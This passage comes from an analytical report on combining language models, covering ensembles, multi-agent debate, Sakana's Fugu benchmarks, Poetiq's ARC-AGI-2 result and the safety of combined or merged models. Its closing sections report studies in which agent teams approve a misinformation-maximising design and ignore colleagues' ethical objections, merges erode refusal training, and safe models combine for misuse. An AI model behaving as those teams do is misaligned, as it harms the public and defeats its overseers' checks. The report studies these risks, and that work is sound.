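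In binding-set contraction, the oddest of the three, the limit runs the other way, so the model can't produce rubbish without at least as much good material. Here q is only 0.2. The model could produce pure good material, but no reward will make it do so, because a mixture scores higher on every feature. One unit of ingredient 3 scores 0.2 on each, while a quarter-unit of each kind of rubbish with half a unit of good material scores 0.35. The designer can still get [1, 0, 1] from one copy and [0, 1, 1] from another, and keep the common part, [0, 0, 1]. Both original outputs contain as much rubbish as the limit allows, which means the limit is binding for them, but it isn't binding for the combined output.

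Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that combining gives the designer nothing new unless at least one of these mechanisms is at work. Feasibility expansion is always enough to make a new output available under some set of features. The other two are not always enough, so the paper gives stronger versions of them that determine exactly when combining helps. Keeping only the common part therefore never helps with a model that has no limits on what it can produce, however clumsy the prompts, although adding outputs together still can.

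They also tried the idea with GPT-4o-mini. The task was to list papers on computational complexity and macroeconomics, but the prompts could mention only "computer science theory" and "economics". Merging two lists gave 43% complexity papers and 47% macroeconomics papers, while the closest single prompt gave 74% complexity papers and no macroeconomics papers. When a single prompt could name both narrow topics, it did about as well as the merged list, so the advantage here came from the researchers' restriction on the prompts.

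The framework is deliberately simple. It assumes that models maximise reward perfectly and without randomness, that their limits are linear, and that they never respond to one another, so it doesn't cover debate. It shows only that new outputs become available, not that they are more accurate, and it doesn't compare the cost of several queries with that of one longer query.

### Ensembles trained on limited data

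The clearest gain from combining models comes from a training experiment. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University studied how to train the best possible language model when text is scarce but computation is plentiful. They trained on only 200 million tokens of web text and measured the loss on text held back from training.

Under these conditions, a single model starts to memorise the text, and its loss rises, if it reads the text too many times or has too many parameters. The researchers prevented this by using up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Larger models then did steadily better. By fitting a curve to the losses of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that even an infinitely large model's loss would not fall below 3.43.

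They then trained several 300-million-parameter models on the same text, varying only the random starting weights and the order of the text, and averaged the models' scores for each possible next token. The estimated limit for an ensemble of infinitely many such models was 3.34. Three models, with 900 million parameters in total, were enough to beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Increasing both the size and the number of models lowered the ensemble's estimated limit to 3.17. The usual recipe, with weaker weight decay, would need about 5.17 times as much text to match that.

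| Recipe, on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Usual recipe, one model | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one model (estimated limit) | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models (estimated limit) | 3.34 |
| Ensemble of ever larger models (estimated limit) | 3.17 |

Ensembles probably outperform single models because text often contains several clues to the next word, an explanation Kim, Kotha and colleagues take from earlier theory. A single model tends to learn only one clue, while models with different starting weights learn different ones. Consistent with this, the best ensembles used members that had each trained slightly too long, so tuning each member to perform best alone made the ensemble worse.

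The researchers distilled an eight-member ensemble into one model of 300 million parameters by training it on text the ensemble had written. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model of that size, and it also beat the 3.43 limit. It learned better from text the members had written separately than from text they had written jointly.

The limits are extrapolations, but the team also measured the effect directly. The largest ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. It is more doubtful whether the benefit continues at larger scales. The experiments went up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is tiny by commercial standards, and the prediction beyond that rests on a fitted curve.

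### Groups and single models on the same budget

Five agents that debate for three rounds make fifteen calls to a model. If a researcher compares them with a single call, any improvement may come from the extra calls rather than the debate. A fairer test gives the single model a similar amount of computation, most simply by having it answer the question several times and taking the most common answer.

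The choice of comparison can reverse the result. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), which re-examines nine published studies, gives an example from Choi and colleagues (2025). A debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with an average of 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a plain vote among the answers the five agents gave before the debate.

Some studies compared groups of models with both a single model's one answer and a vote among several of its answers. In those studies, groups beat the single answer in 123 cases, but 53 of those wins disappeared against the vote. Most of the 53 were small enough to have been chance. Against single models that could take several samples or had a similar budget, groups scored 4.2 points lower on average. That average is a poor guide to how often groups help in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits.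 *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) found something similar in systems designed by software. Seven of the fourteen final designs amounted to repeated sampling with a vote, and four of those seven scored below the ordinary version of that method.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested models on questions that required linking several facts. They fixed the number of thinking tokens, which make up the text a model writes to itself before answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four models and two question sets.

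| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Planner with workers in sequence | Debate | Separate answers with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The groups outperformed the single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either kind of system to reason usefully. With more tokens, the single agent matched or beat the groups while using fewer resources.

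In Tran and Kiela's argument from information theory, C is everything that a single agent can read, M is the messages that agents pass to one another, and Y is the right answer. Since the agents write M from C, M can lose information about the answer but can't add any, or in symbols I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of what it reads, which real models don't do. When they replaced 30% of the input tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the planner and its workers did clearly better.

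The weaker system solved some questions that the other missed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the sequential group was right on 72 of 1,175 questions, and only the single agent was right on 124. A selector that picked the correct answer whenever either system had it would have scored 39%, compared with the single agent's 33%, but neither system included one.

Discussion can also spread errors. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model in which, each round, an agent with a wrong answer has a 20% chance of switching to the right one, and an agent with the right answer has a 10% chance of switching to a wrong one. A group that starts at 50% accuracy gains 0.5 × 0.2 and loses 0.5 × 0.1, so it improves by 5 percentage points. A group that starts at 80% gains 0.2 × 0.2 and loses 0.8 × 0.1, so it gets 4 points worse. Accuracy stays the same if it starts at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%.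 Real agents don't switch at constant rates, but in the paper's experiment with five copies of a small Llama model, all five agreed on a wrong answer on 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% when the copies never communicated.

Question-and-answer tests may understate what groups can do, because groups are mainly useful for dividing up long tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and the same maximum number of steps. On financial research, an orchestrator with several agents raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. The work was easy to divide because the agents could look into different sources at once. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, the single agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best team 34.6% and the worst 17.0%. Making a wall there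 takes three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. Teams assigned the recipe to one agent and an unnecessary inventory check to another, and used up their budget on messages. On software engineering, every kind of team did slightly worse than the single agent.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. This fits the arithmetic of discussion, but it is a rule of thumb. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the statistical effect behind it is not significant under a stricter correction in the original paper. They then tested the rule in about 7,950 simulated customer service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Each team had an orchestrator, an agent that used the database and an adviser on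 company policy, and had to stay within a token limit based on the single agent's use.

The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and business and tied in the other, with an average loss of 28 points in the main analysis. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. Without the limit, it could at best match the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens. A design flaw that Yang and Shi report partly explains the size of the loss. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent failed to carry out about three-quarters of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi prepared a fix but didn't run the full experiment with it. The result is therefore better evidence that a plausible-looking team can fail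 badly than that teams can't do customer service.

In all these equal-budget experiments, the agents in a team ran on the same model, so the experiments test whether discussion and division of labour help, but not whether using different models does. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names less correlated errors between models as one way for a group to gain. In a small trial, however, pairing Llama with a Qwen model lowered the correlation between errors by 0.175 but raised the score of the vote by only 0.3 points. TRINITY did benefit from its mixture of models, but it used a trained coordinator to choose among them, while the Llama and Qwen models were combined only by voting.

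## What does a benchmark score measure when several models are tested as one?

An aggregate's benchmark score depends on its members' abilities, how well the system chooses among them or combines their work, how many attempts it makes, and the software around it. A single score doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Sakana Fugu, a product that combines models from several companies, is a good example because its maker published scores for the system and for three of its members.

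### How Fugu works

Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind TRINITY and the Conductor, released Fugu on 22 June 2026. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. The basic version, also called Fugu, is a router that builds on TRINITY but drops its roles, so the orchestrator only chooses which member gets the input. Fugu Ultra builds on the Conductor and writes plans of up to five steps.

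To train the router, Sakana ran every member several times on each question in a large collection and averaged its scores. The training target for member j was

p(j) = exp(r̄ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(r̄ₖ/τ)

where r̄ⱼ is the member's average score on that question and τ sets how strongly the target favours the best member. Suppose three members average 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. With τ at 0.1, their targets are about 73%, 27% and 0.2%, so the router learns that the runner-up is also a reasonable choice. Sakana then tuned the router on long coding sessions, using TRINITY's evolutionary method.

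The router chooses a member at every turn, so it can use several members on one long task. On a set of command-line tasks, it alternated between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, bringing in Opus at critical debugging points. On a test where each question takes a single turn, though, each of Fugu's answers comes from one member.

Ultra can combine drafts. One test question asked how a position in the computer game Heroes of Might and Magic III would turn out. Gemini got a defence statistic wrong, GPT misapplied a rule, and a second run of Gemini combined the correct parts of both answers. A system that only picks one of the drafts could not have done this, because both were wrong. Sakana chose this example, so we can't infer from it how often combining drafts corrects their errors.

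### Fugu's scores beside its members' scores

The June pool included Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Sakana AI calls the pool large but doesn't name the other members. The pool excluded Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview because they were not publicly accessible. The last column of the table is Ultra's score minus the best score among the three named members.

| Test | Fugu | Fugu Ultra | Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Ultra minus best |
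|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 59.0 | 73.7 | 69.2 | 54.2 | 58.6 | +4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 80.2 | 82.1 | 74.6 | 70.3 | 78.2 | +3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 92.9 | 93.2 | 87.8 | 88.5 | 85.3 | +4.7 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 87.8 | 90.8 | 84.8 | 82.9 | 88.4 | +2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many fields) | 47.2 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 41.4 | +0.2 |
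| CharXiv Reasoning (charts) | 85.1 | 86.6 | 84.2 | 83.3 | 84.1 | +2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 92.0 | 94.3 | 93.6 | +1.2 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 60.1 | 58.7 | 53.5 | 58.9 | 56.1 | −0.2 |
| τ³ Banking (talking to a simulated customer) | 21.7 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Long Context Reasoning (long documents) | 74.7 | 73.3 | 67.7 | 72.7 | 74.3 | −1.0 |
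| MRCRv2 (finding items in long texts) | 86.6 | 93.6 | 87.9 | 84.9 | 94.8 | −1.2 |

Ultra beats its best named member on seven tests, ties on one and loses on three. The router also wins on seven but loses on the other four, including by 10.2 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 8.2 on MRCRv2.

Some of these gaps are too small to mean anything. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, so Ultra's lead there is five questions, and two equally good systems would usually differ by more than that by chance. SciCode has 288 subproblems, and Ultra's deficit there is about half of one. If we count both as ties, Ultra has six wins, three ties and two losses. Its 4.7-point lead on LiveCodeBench is about 50 questions out of 1,055, far too many to explain by chance.

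The best member also changes from test to test. Among the three, Opus leads on software engineering, Gemini on graduate-level science and GPT-5.5 on command-line tasks. The average over all eleven tests is a crude measure, but it would matter to a customer who wants one model for everything. GPT-5.5 averages 70.5, Opus 70.2 and Gemini 67.5. Someone who knew in advance which member was best on each test, and used it, would average 72.8. The router averages 71.9, which is higher than any named member but lower than that test-by-test choice.

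Ultra averages 74.4, 3.9 points above GPT-5.5. Choosing the best member model for each test would account for 2.3 of those points. The other 1.6 or so could come from other methods, such as choosing a model for each question, combining drafts or making more attempts.

### What Sakana measured and what it borrowed

Sakana ran its own tests of Fugu but took most of the member models' scores from elsewhere. It used figures from the models' developers for SWE-Bench Pro, GPQA Diamond and MRCRv2, and outside leaderboards for LiveCodeBench, SciCode, τ³ Banking and Long Context Reasoning. LiveCodeBench Pro is the only test on which Sakana ran all three named members. Ultra led by 2.4 points on that test, and the router trailed GPT-5.5 by 0.6.

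On the ordinary LiveCodeBench, where the members' scores came from the testing firm Vals AI, the router led by 4.4 points. The two tests use different problems, so the contrast is only weak evidence that test conditions produced part of the larger lead. Sakana had patched the LiveCodeBench software because it could crash on legitimate programs. For SciCode, it updated three code libraries because the outdated versions could make correct solutions fail. Both repairs are sensible, but they favour Fugu if the borrowed scores came from unrepaired software.

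The scaffolds may differ too. Sakana tested Fugu on SWE-Bench Pro with a deliberately minimal scaffold and compared the result with scores that developers had reported for their own models. If the developers used richer scaffolds, the comparison puts Fugu at a disadvantage. Sakana also tried a second scaffold and found consistent results, so the 4.5-point lead probably doesn't depend on one setup. The Terminal-Bench comparison is better matched, because Sakana used developers' scores only when they came from the same scaffold, and otherwise used scores from the public leaderboard.

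A subtler problem is that a model may have seen the questions in training. Sakana chose tests that its own models had not seen, but this covers only the orchestrator, because other companies trained the members. If one member has memorised some of a test's questions, that can raise the aggregate's score as easily as real skill can.

The report gives no running costs for the eleven tests, so readers can't tell how GPT-5.5 or Opus would have done with Ultra's budget. Sakana also didn't test the product with one of its models removed, although the TRINITY paper included a run in which GPT-5 filled every role. Without such a run, Ultra's gains could come from mixing models or from giving good models several attempts and a chance to check their work.

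Sakana labels its score table a "Model Card". The card covers the two complete systems and the three named members. It has no score for the unnamed members or for the router's choices, such as how often it picked a member that could solve the problem. Elsewhere in the report, Sakana usefully charts how often each system used each member on several tests, but all the results concern capability rather than safety.

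Sakana also ran the systems on some practical tasks under identical settings, which avoids the problem with borrowed scores. In one, each system ran 123 experiments to improve the training code of a small language model. Ultra's final error averaged 0.9774, against 0.9781 for the best single model. Each system had three runs, and the spread between runs was larger than that gap. Ultra had a larger lead on another task, which was to find the reading order of old Japanese letters whose writers scattered the characters over the page. The program it wrote scored 0.776 on 25 pages, the best single model's scored 0.642, and the router's scored 0.473. Sakana hid the single models' names and shuffled their labels between tasks, so outsiders can't tell which model set the baseline.

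### User tests and later versions

Early users were less impressed than the scores would suggest. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) collected their reactions. The AI researcher Ethan Mollick called Ultra "incredibly slow" because his usual coding tests took 30 minutes, and he found that the results fell short of Fable's. Another user spent a five-hour quota on a single prompt and got a game that needed seven or eight rounds of fixes before it would run. Ultra's code reviews won more praise. One of the roughly 500 people in Sakana AI's beta programme reported that it raised more than twenty issues where other tools flagged about three. That may be a large improvement, depending on how many of the issues were real.

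One user, Mark Santos, had Ultra and Opus 4.8 each build a clone of the game Crossy Road. Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, though Santos liked Ultra's version less. This was a single trial, but it shows that an aggregate isn't always the more expensive option.

Fugu has since changed considerably under the same name. In July, Sakana AI's *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* reported gains of up to 7.9 points after the newest frontier models joined the pool. Better members would raise the score even if the orchestrator had not improved, so the figure doesn't measure progress in orchestration. To separate the orchestrator's contribution from that of the new members, Sakana would have to publish those members' own scores on the same tests.

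Version 2 followed on 11 September and was still current in December. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reported the best or joint-best score on five of eight tests, none of which was among the eleven from June. On Chartography, a test of reading charts and data, Ultra v2 scored 48.3, against 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Opus 5. Fable 5 was not in the pool, so the large margin over it is a strong result for the product. But it doesn't measure the gain from combining models. That depends on the scores of the models in Ultra v2's pool, which the announcement doesn't list.

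The same announcement introduced Fugu Max, which draws on a larger pool of open and specialised models, including Nvidia's Nemotron family. Sakana says Fugu Max's output tokens cost 40–60% less than those of three competing models. The saving per task may be smaller, or there may be none, because an orchestrator may use many more tokens to finish the same job.

Customers may not be using the configuration that Sakana tested. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, they can exclude models from the basic Fugu's pool, for instance to meet privacy rules, whereas the pools of Ultra and Max are fixed. If a customer excludes Opus, the system is still called Fugu but may well score differently. Customers also can't check which models handled a request, because Sakana doesn't reveal this.

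### Poetiq: many attempts by one model

Published accounts often treat Poetiq's result on ARC-AGI-2 as a success for combining models. In each of the benchmark's puzzles, the solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2025), the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, verified in December 2025 that Poetiq's system scored 54% at about $30 a task. The best single commercial model at the time, Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task.

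Poetiq's verified system ran on a single model. ARC Prize lists it as a refinement of Gemini 3 Pro, meaning that a program asks the model for a solution, checks it, sends back the faults and asks again. Poetiq's published code, which GitCode (2025) mirrors, has settings for one, two or eight "experts" and up to ten rounds, but the experts all use Gemini 3 Pro. It is unclear from the settings how many experts the verified run used. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes Poetiq's approach as combining Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 and open models. That may be true of the company's work in general, but not of the verified entry.

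Poetiq's entry is therefore not an aggregate of different models, so it shows how much repeated attempts and checking can achieve with a single model. The 23-point rise from Gemini 3 Pro's own 31% was about five times Ultra's largest lead over its best named member.

| System | Model inside | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Itself | 31% | $0.81 |
| Opus 4.5 | Itself | 37.6% | $2.20 |
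| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google's slower reasoning system | 45% | $77.16 |
| Poetiq | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $31 |
| Imbue | Kimi K2.5 | 34.0%, up from 12.1% | $2.67 |
| Imbue | Gemini 3 Flash | 61.4%, up from 34.0% | $2.42 |
| Imbue | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95% | $8.71 |

Poetiq's run cost about 38 times as much as one ordinary answer from Gemini 3 Pro. An equal-cost comparison would let Gemini 3 Pro answer each puzzle 38 times and take a vote, but ARC Prize's results include no such run. The figures for Deep Think, Google's own way of spending more on reasoning, are a partial substitute. According to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025), Deep Think cost over twice as much as Poetiq's run and scored 9 points lower, so Poetiq's gain came from how it spent the money as well as how much it spent.

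The puzzles suit this method unusually well because each comes with worked examples, and a program can reject any proposed rule that fails to reproduce them. Many real tasks have no such check, so a loop may only refine a wrong answer without correcting it.

In February 2026, the AI company Imbue (2026) published the last three results in the table. It applied the same evolutionary search program and prompts to three models. Imbue ran these tests itself, so its scores are most useful when compared with the same models' starting scores. Even so, its 95% for under $9 with a single model suggests that Poetiq's 54% for $31, a record in December 2025, was not a limit on what one model can do.

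Repeated attempts could explain part of Ultra's lead in the same way, especially in programming, where the member models can run their code and see the errors. Testing a version of Ultra in which one model performed every step would show how large that part is.

### How ARC Prize classifies such systems

ARC Prize added a leaderboard category called Model Refinements when it verified Poetiq's entry. The label keeps readers from mistaking a model run in a loop for a better model. ARC Prize tests ordinary models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without a scaffold or tools, so comparing Gemini 3 Pro's 31% with Poetiq's 54% means comparing a bare model with the same model given help.

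ARC Prize currently has two leaderboards. The Verified Leaderboard covers models that it tests itself, mostly commercial ones whose APIs bring in more than $10 million a month. The revenue rule favours products that have to work for many customers over systems tuned for the test. Anyone can submit a system to the Community Leaderboard, where it gets a light review but normally no verification.

An exceptional community entry can move up if its makers publish everything needed to run it and it finishes within 12 hours for no more than $10,000. ARC Prize checks the code and then runs it on puzzles that are not public. On ARC-AGI-2, it accepts the score only if it is within 3 points of the system's score on the public puzzles, because a larger gap may mean the makers tuned the system to the public ones. ARC Prize calculates costs from retail prices and publishes the settings for each model it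 tests.

For ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of interactive games, the policy also separates results by scaffold. "Standard" results use the same minimal interface for every provider, while "provider adapter" results let a provider's own software manage the model's memory. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists competition entries, which run under strict computing limits, in a separate category.

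These rules sort entries by openness, cost and scaffold, but not by the number of models inside, so a loop around one model and a team of seven could be in the same category. Fugu would fit awkwardly because Sakana keeps its orchestration private. It couldn't qualify as open source, so it would have to qualify as a commercial API.

Commercial systems may also make it harder to distinguish a model from the system built around it. ARC Prize expects developers to move refinement loops "behind the API", where outsiders can't see them. It also has evidence that its puzzles have reached the training data. While solving one, Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the benchmark's colour code, although the test prompt didn't mention colours. A model can therefore have practised the format even if the test questions are private.

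### A procedure for reporting an aggregate's score

Six pieces of information would let a reader work out where an aggregate's score comes from.

1. **The declared configuration.** This lists the members and their exact versions, the orchestrator, the instructions, the tools, and the limits on steps and retries. It should also give the share of requests that each member handled. An operator who wants to keep the routing secret can show it to the evaluator in confidence.

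2. **The best-member baseline.** The evaluator runs every member on the same questions, with the same scaffold, number of retries and marking. Scores from developers and leaderboards are a useful check on these runs but a poor replacement for them.

3. **An equal-cost comparison.** The best member gets the aggregate's whole budget, to spend on repeated answers with a vote or on a refinement loop. Sakana reports tokens and cost for each request, so any paying customer could run this comparison for Fugu. Prices change and may include discounts, so the evaluator should publish token counts as well.

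4. **Removal of one member at a time.** The fall in the score is what that member adds when all the others are present. Two similar members can each appear useless because each covers for the other, so it is worth removing such pairs together. Customers can already exclude members from the basic Fugu, but only Sakana could do this test on Ultra.

5. **The selection ceiling.** The evaluator can calculate this from the baseline runs by counting the questions that at least one member got right. A score well below the ceiling leaves room for a better selector.

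6. **The date and version.** Sakana expects to spend about two weeks preparing an update after a new frontier model comes out, so a report on Fugu may go out of date quickly. Any change of member, orchestrator or settings calls for at least a partial retest.

Here is how such a report might look for the invented assistant with members A, B and C, now with an orchestrator in charge.

| Run | Correct out of 100 | Cost per question |
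|---|---|---|
| Full assistant | 84 | $0.12 |
| A alone, one answer | 80 | $0.03 |
| A alone, four answers and a vote | 83 | $0.12 |
| Assistant without A | 75 | $0.09 |
| Assistant without B | 84 | $0.08 |
| Assistant without C | 81 | $0.10 |
| Selection ceiling | 95 | – |

The assistant beats A by 4 points, but by only 1 when A gets the same budget. B seems to raise the cost without raising the score. C, the weakest member, seems to add 3 points, perhaps because it can answer questions that the others can't. An operator who saw only the members' separate scores would probably have dropped C first.

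A hundred questions are too few to be sure of any of this. Suppose the assistant corrected 9 of A's mistakes and made 5 of its right answers wrong, for the net gain of 4. If each of those 14 changes had been equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 42% of the time. Evaluators should therefore publish both counts, since the difference between two scores doesn't show how many answers changed.

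## Do safety tests of each model still hold for the combination?

Sakana's published scores for Fugu measure capability, so a customer concerned about safety might look to the tests run by the developers of its member models. Those tests set a firm limit on the whole system's risk only when every member sees the full request and the system returns one member's answer unchanged. If the system divides the work or its members influence one another, someone has to test the system itself.

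### What member tests can limit

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. One agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and a forbidden capability f requires both. Neither agent can reach f alone, so each passes its own test, but together they can reach it.

Spera describes a system by rules of the form "these capabilities together give that one". To find everything the system can reach, a program starts with the capabilities the system already has, adds the result of every rule whose requirements are all present, and repeats until nothing changes. In one of Spera's examples, a travel assistant can work out the best price only when it has the customer's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. Joint requirements like this are evidently common, since 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from public tests of tool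 use contained them, but that figure doesn't measure how often they lead to anything dangerous.

The calculation is fast, but it needs a complete list of rules, and nobody has one for a large language model. Spera, who works for an AI company and has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known about similar effects. The proof rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how often real combinations fail.

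How much an evaluator can learn about the combined system from tests of each model depends on whether they want to know what the system can do, what it refuses to do, or what it tends to do unasked.

Whether capability results still hold depends on how the system combines its members. Suppose that A, B and C from the running example can complete 2, 3 and 4 of 100 harmful test tasks. If the assistant sends each task to one member and returns the answer unchanged, it can complete at most 9, given the same number of attempts. If an orchestrator splits each task into parts for different members, their individual results set no upper limit. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found that combinations succeeded at misuse tasks where each model alone mostly failed.

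The maximum number of harmful requests a combined system will answer depends on how it handles disagreement among its models. Suppose models A and B each answer 1 of 100 harmful requests and model C answers 10. If the system passes a refused request to the next model, it answers whenever any of the three would, which is between 10 and 12 times. If a single refusal blocks the answer, it answers at most once. Both figures assume that every model sees the whole request, because a model's test result may not apply when it receives only a fragment.

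Tests of individual models are least useful for predicting what the combined system will do without being asked, such as exceeding its instructions or leaving out a warning. An agent's behaviour can depend on what other agents have just written, and a test of one agent alone doesn't include those messages.

### What merging does to safety training

Test results for a merged model's parents can be a poor guide to the merged model's safety. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Skills Meet Safety*, which tested 120 merged models. They merged each of three open-weight models with a version trained for mathematics or with an "uncensored" version that had lost much of its tendency to refuse, using four merging methods at five strengths. They then gave every merged model 400 harmful requests in plain form. The table shows the share of requests that the models answered.

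| Starting model | Before merging | After merging with the mathematics version | After merging with the uncensored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | As low as 9% | Up to 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | As low as 7% | Up to 54% |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 51–65% | 51–65% |

The apparent improvement from the mathematics version is mostly an artefact, which Ma and colleagues traced largely to how their automated judges scored requests for copyrighted text. The Mistral result is more informative. Mistral's safety training was weak to begin with, and the harmless mathematics version did about as much damage as the uncensored one. The choice of merging method hardly mattered. An evaluator therefore can't predict the effect of adding even a harmless skill without knowing the starting model. Ma and colleagues also warn that a good score on plain requests doesn't show how well a model will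 resist a determined attacker.

Safety can suffer even when both parent models have had safety training. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues trained one copy of a small Gemma model to sort medical requests into four levels of harm and another to refuse harmful requests. The sorting model was right 77% of the time, and the refusing model refused 88% of harmful requests. Merging the two by four standard methods produced models that still refused 81–85% of harmful requests, but none sorted more than 12.9% of requests correctly, which is worse than guessing at random among the four levels.

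The two sets of weight changes barely pointed in opposing directions, but those from refusal training were four to five times as large in each layer, and Choudhary and colleagues think they outweighed the others. Refusal training had also used about 29 times as many examples, so the researchers repeated it with equal amounts of data. Three of the four methods still sorted no more than 10.5% correctly. The fourth reached 20%, but its refusal rate fell to 29%. The experiment covered only one model, with 1 billion parameters, and one pair of skills, so the effects may differ in size in larger models. But it shows how a merged model could pass a test of refusals alone despite having lost another safety skill.

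Merging can also repair safety training, depending largely on what goes into the merge. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics raised its rate of harmful answers on one test from 11.3% to 28.3%. The researchers then compared the changes in each layer with the direction in which safety training had originally moved the weights. Where a layer had strayed from that direction, they merged it with the same layer of a version trained for safety. The harmful rate fell to 8.8%, and the mathematics score stayed at about 78%.

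The parent models might set a limit on how unsafe a merge can be when one parent is a tuned version of the other. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that a merge between a tuned model and its own base is at least as safe as the base, which anyone can already download. Tests that varied the base's share in merges for two models are consistent with this. As that share rose, scores for avoiding toxic text fell to about the base's level, while the Qwen model's score on hazardous knowledge stayed between 60% and 62%. Merging therefore changed how readily the Qwen model produced toxic text much more than it changed the model's hazardous knowledge. These results support the argument but don't prove it, and they wouldn't cover a merge with a third model.

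Song and Zheng add that a merged model's safety may vary with the ability a request draws on. A single average could hide this variation, so evaluators should report safety results separately for mathematics, code and other uses.

### Groups that behave differently from their members

The most detailed comparison of a team with a single agent is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents with different roles, all using the same model. In ten tasks, the AI acted as a business consultancy, with cases based on conduct that US regulators had penalised. One client, a regional bank that wanted higher profits, was based on a company that had paid $355 million over discriminatory lending. The two software tasks involved a news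 recommender, for which false stories drew more views, and a hospital policy that weighed costs against missed cases of sepsis.

An automated grader scored the consultancy proposals for how well they followed the constitution, Anthropic's published description of how its Claude models should behave. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a scale from 1 to 7. The single agent refused more often, which explains part of the gap, but the gap was still 2.27 points among proposals that took on the task. Human raters scored 74 proposals without knowing which system had written each one, and gave the single agent 0.72 and the team 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams did better on the business goals.

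Transcripts suggest how this happened. A manager divided the task, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did them without considering the ethics of the whole plan. Some agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one agent designed a recommender that maximised misinformation and asked another for approval. The second agent approved the design even though it had written a more balanced version itself.

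With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap on the 0-to-1 scale fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task, but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed no gap, although GPT-4.1 scored low both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the team's procedures. Shen and colleagues designed every task so that ethics and profit would conflict. The study is good evidence that a team can behave worse than its members, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

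Discussion can shift models' moral judgements too. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it was to harm one person for the benefit of others. Each model did this alone and after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself. When the harm was direct, such as pushing someone to their death to save five people, discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.8. For individual models, the factor ranged from about 1.8 for GPT-4.1, where the effect was clear only in groups of three, to 5.2 for Gemma 3. Ratings of indirect harm did not change significantly. Some moral philosophers would welcome the shift, so it is better described as a change in behaviour than as a decline in safety, but testing one copy alone would not have revealed it.

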